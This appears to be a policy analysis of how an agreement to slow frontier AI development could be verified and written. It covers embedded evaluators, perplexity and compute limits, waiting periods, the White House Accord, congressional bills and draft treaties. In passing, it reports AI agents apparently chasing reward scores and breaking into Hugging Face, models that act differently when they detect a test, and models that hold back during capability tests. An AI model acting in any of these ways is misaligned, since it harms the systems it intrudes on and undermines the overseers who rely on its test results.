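| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research emphasises its right to say publicly what it couldn't examine. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so just because the findings are unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, Mowshowitz reports.

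In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to additional employees.

These safety reviews are useful, but none of the four is meant to check how much compute OpenAI uses for training or whether it has slowed down. Reviewers verifying a pause would need a different assignment and access to chip records, job schedules and the list of models in internal use. METR's wider access at Anthropic comes closer to this.

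Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't refuse, choose or dismiss its examiners, and regulators can punish it for what the examiners find. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and METR can only publish its findings. Bank examiners usually have to keep theirs confidential, so METR has more freedom in that respect.

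Critics object that evaluators who depend on a lab's money or goodwill won't be tough enough. Anthropic's conditions require evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Even so, being paid by the company under review doesn't necessarily make an evaluator lenient. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, gets its budget from fees on the banks it supervises, but the banks can't withhold the fees if they dislike a report. The more serious objection is that a lab can decline to renew an evaluator's access, which gives the evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

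Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. It also reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks six people can't audit a frontier lab. But a team that size could answer a narrow question, such as whether a particular training run has started.

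Even well-placed examiners achieve little if nobody acts on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

### Perplexity as a limit

Inspectors also need a quantity to measure. Pachocki made his case for perplexity on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

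log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Its log-perplexity is (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223)/3 = 0.77, and its perplexity is 2.15. On average, it is as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. A better model that gives the same tokens 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9 has a log-perplexity of 0.51 and a perplexity of 1.67.

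OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.80 developed what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects another jump between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what it will bring. He wants the first of his common limits to hold until developers reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

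On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened this into a proposal that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

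Perplexity has the advantage that a lab can track it during pre-training, before the model is finished. Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but he objects to a limit based on it, partly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

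| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have had little effect on the development of reasoning models.

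Kaplan also thinks labs could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning can teach agents to chase scores, which is apparently what OpenAI's agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face. A perplexity limit could therefore encourage the kind of training that worries people most.

Labs normally want good benchmark scores, but a lab near a limit would want a bad one. It could choose test text that its model handles poorly, or change how it divides text into tokens. If two models each have a total log-loss of 80 on the same passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Evaluators could fix this by dividing the log-loss by the number of characters instead, and could prevent some of the other tricks by testing every lab's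 base models on the same secret text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't currently check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

Pachocki acknowledges that labs use different data, that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Near that minimum, small improvements in perplexity could bring large gains in ability. Perplexity is useful as a shared measurement but a poor limit on its own. The limit would be harder to evade if evaluators also tested the finished model.

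### Compute, capability tests and AI's share of research

A limit on compute is useful because inspectors can estimate compute from chips and hours, and can apply the limit before training starts. But the limit becomes less meaningful as software improves because, as Epoch AI explains, developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the amount required halves every eight months. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow eight times as much effective training after two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and lower limits are harder to check.

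Existing compute thresholds may already be too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and an agreement that applied the same threshold to single training runs might not have stopped those models.

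Capability tests come closer to measuring what people fear, such as whether a model can hack a network or evade its monitors. They also reflect gains from reinforcement learning. But a lab can't run them until it has a model to test, and by then it may have already crossed the limit. The lab could also hold back during the test or not mention its strongest model. Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models, and the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2.

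Models may distort test results if they can tell they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that more capable models are better at spotting signs of an artificial test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but enforcing a treaty limit requires an accurate score for each model.

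Anyone worried about recursive self-improvement would ideally limit how much AI speeds up AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises relevant figures that Anthropic has begun to publish. Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributes to more than 90%. However, a lab decides for itself what counts as leading, and could reduce its figure by putting a person nominally in charge of each task.

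Measuring the speed-up directly is difficult. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A lab accused of breaking a limit of 1.5 times could point to the lower end of such a range. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. Some of the evidence inspectors most need would therefore be dangerous to share.

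A waiting period is much easier to check. Amodei wants the law to require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). An embedded evaluator with access to the right logs could see when training ended and when researchers first used the model. The lab could keep using its older models in the meantime, so a waiting period delays each round of self-improvement without preventing it.

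Kaplan recommends combining several of these measures, including benchmarks for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, data on AI's contribution to research, embedded auditors and a delay before internal use. A combination is harder to game than any single number, but it gives the parties more to argue about. A first agreement would therefore probably do better with a few simple rules, such as a compute limit and a waiting period.

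### Checking companies and checking states

American labs would be much easier to check than a rival state. They often rent computing power from cloud companies, which keep records for billing, and employees move from one lab to another. Congress could require the labs to admit inspectors, hand over records and testify under oath. A lab might still cheat, but it would have to deceive its own staff, suppliers and government.

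A state can order its suppliers to lie and punish anyone who talks. It may also suspect inspectors of spying, with some reason, because the details that prove what a chip is doing could help a rival train a better model. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust a monitoring device that only the other built. Many of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine therefore try to prove a claim without revealing anything else.

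The United States might not need to solve this problem before slowing its own labs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the Chinese labs' lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if they couldn't learn from American work. It concludes that America could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead, because slower American labs would give Chinese labs less to copy. If so, checks on American labs would be enough for a while, though not for a long pause during which China developed its own methods.

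The following table gives a rough judgement of what inspectors could check in late 2026, assuming that the parties cooperated.

| Claim | Among American labs | Between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| No very large pre-training run at a declared site | Yes, from computing records | Yes if the site shuts down; difficult if it keeps serving customers |
| Declared chips are all the chips | Mostly, from sales and cloud records | Only partly, even with good intelligence |
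| Permitted work is not a cover | Partly, through embedded evaluators | Needs secure chips or trusted data centres, which are years away |
| Researchers wait before using a new model | Yes, from internal logs | Not yet, because inspectors would have to monitor every copy |
| AI speeds up research by less than a set amount | Only very roughly | Perhaps never |
| Nobody discovers a better way to train models | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |

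Development of some of the missing technology has to start early if it is to be ready when governments want it. Scher and Thiergart's examples are secure processors for chips, mutually trusted data centres and better protection against model theft. All of these would also help with domestic rules, so governments could begin without first agreeing on a treaty.

Even with better hardware, inspectors won't see everything that researchers learn. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects the smaller-scale research Anthropic has continued during its delay to make up for some of the lost time. A small experiment can produce an idea that makes later training much cheaper. If a pause allows such experiments, the first large training run afterwards could produce a big jump in capability even if inspectors correctly report that every lab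 complied.

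## What a binding agreement would have to contain

Inspectors can only check written terms. By early December 2026, several sets of terms existed, ranging from a short voluntary pledge to a draft treaty that would ban nearly all frontier training.

### Seven parts and the failures they prevent

The record of promises and talks suggests that an agreement to slow down has to settle seven things.

| Part | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
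|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which labs or countries must comply | A rival outside the deal takes the lead, as Google could if only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down |
| Limit | Which activity stops or slows | Labs move their effort elsewhere, for example from pre-training to reinforcement learning |
| Trigger | When the limit starts to apply | Each lab waits for the others, as with the conditional promises of 2026 |
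| Judge | Who decides whether a lab has crossed the limit | Each lab decides its own case |
| Penalty | What a violator loses | A lab drops its promise when keeping it gets expensive |
| Outsiders | How members treat those who stay out | Members lose ground and leave |
| Ending | What lifts the limit, and how a member may leave | Labs refuse to sign because they fear it will last forever, or it collapses without warning |

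A penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If a lab expects to gain $2 billion by breaking a limit and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of noticing, only a penalty above $4 billion would deter it.

The agreement would also have to say when the pause ends, which is easy to neglect. A fixed date lets labs plan, but the danger may not have passed by then. Ending the pause when a safety test is passed would link its length to the danger, but labs may suspect that whoever runs the test will keep raising the standard. One compromise is a limit that expires on a set date unless the members renew it. Members also need an orderly way to withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, which gives the other members some time to respond.

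### The White House Accord

The main American labs have signed only one of these documents, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI in general. He signed the Accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

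The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also make sure its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports. The companies will also meet regularly to update their standards.

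The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of December, each company must form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

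None of this limits how fast a lab may develop AI. A lab could double its pace and still comply, so the Accord needs no trigger or ending. It covers only six companies, and Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers are outside it. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, it also sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company's audit could measure something different. The text makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued when he rejected Amodei's plan. That may help explain why Meta signed.

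Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord may also have slight legal force. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, defends the voluntary approach for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. But the labs choose their own auditors, as he acknowledges, so a lab that promised to hire an auditor could pick a lenient one without breaking its promise.

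The signatories accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but the administration hasn't proposed such a law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reads the Accord as a step towards lighter regulation, because in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Around the start of February, a government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

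### Amodei's five principles

Amodei welcomed the Accord, but he argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). On 30 November he proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

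1. Labs assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that it has approved, tests and audits the models. Authorities can block release, internal use or training if the risk to society is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each lab with employee-like access.
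4. Labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of capability without meeting matching safety standards.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a reactor's control rod, which "limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. How much the wait would slow a lab depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which the lab may keep using. Suppose a lab could build its next model in 120 days with its newest model, and the work goes 1.5 times as fast with that model as with its predecessor. Each day of waiting then delays the next model by a third of a day. A 90-day wait delays it by 30 days, or 25%, while the 14-day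 wait that Anthropic is trying out delays it by less than five days.

If AI improved until the same job took only 30 days, the lab would have to build the whole next model with the older one. That would take 45 days, 50% longer. So the rule would slow labs more as self-improvement sped up, as a control rod should. But a lab taking 45 days per model would still move far faster than one taking 120.

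Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes a similar criticism in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The arithmetic supports him if models become much better at research. A regulator could lengthen the wait, which Amodei would allow, but it would need to notice the acceleration in time.

A waiting period in one country could also backfire. In Gan's model, a similar delay lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one if a rival keeps racing. The overall chance rises because the delay slows the leader late in the process, when the rival can catch up at a high level of capability.

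Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts security and safety research if the company has found the model safe to use internally. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research. An embedded evaluator could check the dates, but safety research would still be hard to separate from other work, because a model that finds bugs in safety code can also find them in training code.

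Amodei's principles would create a judge with real power, but they don't set the main limit, because the fifth specifies neither a level of capability nor a safety standard. Anthropic was more exact in June about which developers the rules should cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It also wanted regulators to review those figures at least annually.

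Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one by one would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Mowshowitz supports the principles but thinks xAI or Meta could easily game a risk report. He notes that Anthropic already keeps two safety frameworks, one written for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. These objections are good reasons for an agreement to include some rules that need little judgement, such as a waiting period or a cap on compute.

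### The bills in Congress

The bill closest to Amodei's principles is *The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and undergo annual audits, according to BillTrack50's summary. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the government.

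The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes rules under which verifiers could see a lab's unredacted records at any time. If they decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict its development. Breaking the reporting rules could bring fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting six weeks could therefore cost up to $42 million, which is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

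The trigger is the bill's weakest part. *Congress moves at tech pace* approves of the reporting rules, which would require a lab to report a loss of control even if it had caused no harm, but objects that the government could still act only on large events. Fathom (2026), which promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

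The compute threshold could also become a problem. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As better software reduces the compute labs need, more dangerous models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in.

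Other bills each cover one part of the list. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025) would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. In September, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

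Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the country had comprehensive federal rules. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared the labs to drivers racing towards a cliff, who need to brake rather than just ease off the accelerator.

The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence. A summary of the proposal defined it as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate people, for example by overthrowing the government. Models already outperform people at many tasks and do worse at others. If a model had to match people at every task to be banned, a lab could keep finding one where its model fell short. If matching them at some tasks were enough, the ban might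 cover models that people use every day. The temporary pause has a clearer start but no clear end, because a deadlocked Congress could prolong it indefinitely by failing to pass legislation.

Congress has been slow even with milder bills. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that would have had to go through up to eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Obernolte calling this "a frustratingly slow process". Between the bill's introduction and early December, Anthropic released at least three new models. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel that would take over part of their work.

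States can often act faster, so it matters whether a federal law would override theirs. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing certain new duties on developers. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on such laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

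Congress could also pass a short law and let an agency set the numbers. That would make the rules easier to update, but it would give the agency much more power.

### Who would control the regulator?

David Sacks suspected in September that the labs wanted rules mainly to keep competitors out. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says much the same about Amodei's principles. He argues that rules for labs with "armies of lawyers" would let those labs write them and shut everyone else out.

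The thresholds weaken this argument. A start-up that trains no frontier models would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act, and a company with little revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt from Anthropic's June proposal. Such rules would mostly burden the companies accused of wanting them, although they could discourage a well-funded newcomer from trying to catch up.

There is better evidence that big labs try to weaken rules. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says Anthropic's lobbyists have supported only one federal bill, a draft the industry wrote in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has now promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. He says an easy way to prove him wrong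 would be to write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Labs can also capture their regulator after a good law passes. In June Amodei named the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for an AI regulator. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew more about the aircraft than the agency's staff did. One of the planes crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI agency would depend at least as much on the labs' knowledge.

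Le Pogam also worries that the regulator would be a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A president could use that power to punish a lab that had criticised the government, or to help a favoured one. Amodei wants authorities to follow clear procedures, which partly addresses this. Dividing the work would also help, with outside testers establishing the facts, the agency issuing a temporary order with published reasons, and a court able to overturn the order.

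The FRONTIER Act would divide some of this work among competing licensed verifiers, though labs might choose whichever was most lenient. The bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence, and a congressional watchdog would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the labs.

### What China might sign

None of the American proposals would bind China, so critics could object to each that the United States would lose ground. Amodei's answer is to slow China down too, by having Congress block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely. These controls, if they worked, would give American labs more time to be careful. But they would also make a treaty harder to negotiate, because Beijing has little reason to admit inspectors from a country that is trying to hold it back. Washington could perhaps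 offer to relax the controls in return for inspections.

The two governments have only begun to talk. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but he gave no details. They had announced no limit on AI development by early December.

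A hotline is less demanding than any of the four agreements with China that Amodei ranked in September. The easiest of the four, a ban on using AI for purposes such as making biological weapons, would require little trust, since neither government gains if terrorists get such weapons. An agreement on testing models before release would require each side to believe the other's results without seeing its models.

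Amodei ranked a full pause as harder to agree on than a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but the speed limit would be much harder to verify. A short, complete stop to large training runs might therefore be easier to verify than a long, partial slowdown.

### A draft treaty and Plan A

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that the United States and China would lead and govern through a joint executive council.

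The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a group of 16 chips would take about five years to reach the banned level. A hundred such groups working together could reach it in 18 days, so inspectors would have to look for networks of small sites as well as large sites. A monitored site with 100,000 chips could reach it in seven hours, so inspectors would have to account for almost every hour of its work.

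The proposed ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted compute. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the limit. Because better algorithms can make up for missing compute, the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions. These would be the hardest part to define, since ordinary work on making AI cheaper can also make it more capable.

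Members would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and could punish violators with sanctions and visa bans. If necessary, they would disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less convincing against a nuclear power. If the United States and China accused each other of cheating, neither could outvote the other on the council, and the main threat each could make would be to start racing again.

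Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, people would lose the benefits of better AI, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They think the halt might have to last decades, but that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies these drawbacks. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or who expects AI to cure major diseases soon, could reasonably reject such a treaty. Scher and colleagues also say the political will for it does not yet exist.

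Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would keep more of the benefits. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would let AI reach the level of top human experts, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, allow inspectors to count chips, train models only in audited clusters and make its research transparent.

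The later start makes Plan A easier to accept but riskier. The pause would begin when AI could already do most of the research needed for the next step. If both countries keep adding chips, monitoring may not be able to deter cheating for as long as five years. The deal could also come too late, since Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks AI will probably be training its own successors by the end of 2028.

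The following table compares the designs on the parts where they differ most.

| Design | Who is covered | What it limits | What starts the limit | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Nothing | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Nothing until an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk | A government decision |
| Amodei's principles | Labs at or near the frontier | Early research use of new models; unsafe training and release | A big gain in capability, or a failure to meet a standard | 60 to 90 days, or meeting the standard |
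| Sanders–Casar bill | American AI development | Superintelligence; temporarily, advanced AI | The law taking effect | New federal rules for the pause; nothing for the ban |
| Draft treaty | The US and China, then as many states as possible | Large training runs, chips and some research | The treaty taking effect | Confidence that superintelligence would be safe |
| Plan A | The US and China | Frontier development | AI matching top experts, planned for 2035 | A restart planned for 2040 |

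### Growing rules from informal deals

An agreement could start weak and be strengthened over time, as financial auditing was. Many American companies hired outside auditors before Congress required listed companies to do so in the 1930s. For decades the profession largely supervised itself. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, after its auditor had approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees. The next year Congress created a public board to inspect auditors.

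AI auditing could develop in the same order. The Accord gets six companies to hire auditors. The planned standards body, SAFA, would accredit those auditors, and a law like the FRONTIER Act could license them and punish bad ones. The contracts that labs sign now would give lawmakers a tested model to copy. But financial auditing took about seventy years and at least two disasters to get this far.

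Countries can also strengthen a treaty over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to eliminate them. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI treaty could restrict the chip trade in the same way. However, chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned gases, while a lab has nothing as profitable to sell in place of a better model.

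Small first steps can also become an excuse for not taking more. Trump's remark that companies should police themselves shows how a government could use the Accord as an argument against a law. A second agreement is more likely to follow if the first sets a date for it. Scher and colleagues have drafted a version of their treaty that starts from current conditions and builds up to the full agreement in stages.

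Legally binding rules sometimes fail as well. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries accepted binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus 30%. The United States never ratified the protocol, and China had no target. Canada was far above its limit when it announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, and so avoided the penalty. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite heavy pressure from its neighbours and the United States.

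A penalty that applies only to members can drive out the countries that most need restraining. The draft treaty would avoid this by allowing sanctions against non-members too. An American lab can't withdraw from an American law the way a country can withdraw from a treaty, but it can lobby to weaken the law or move some of its research abroad.
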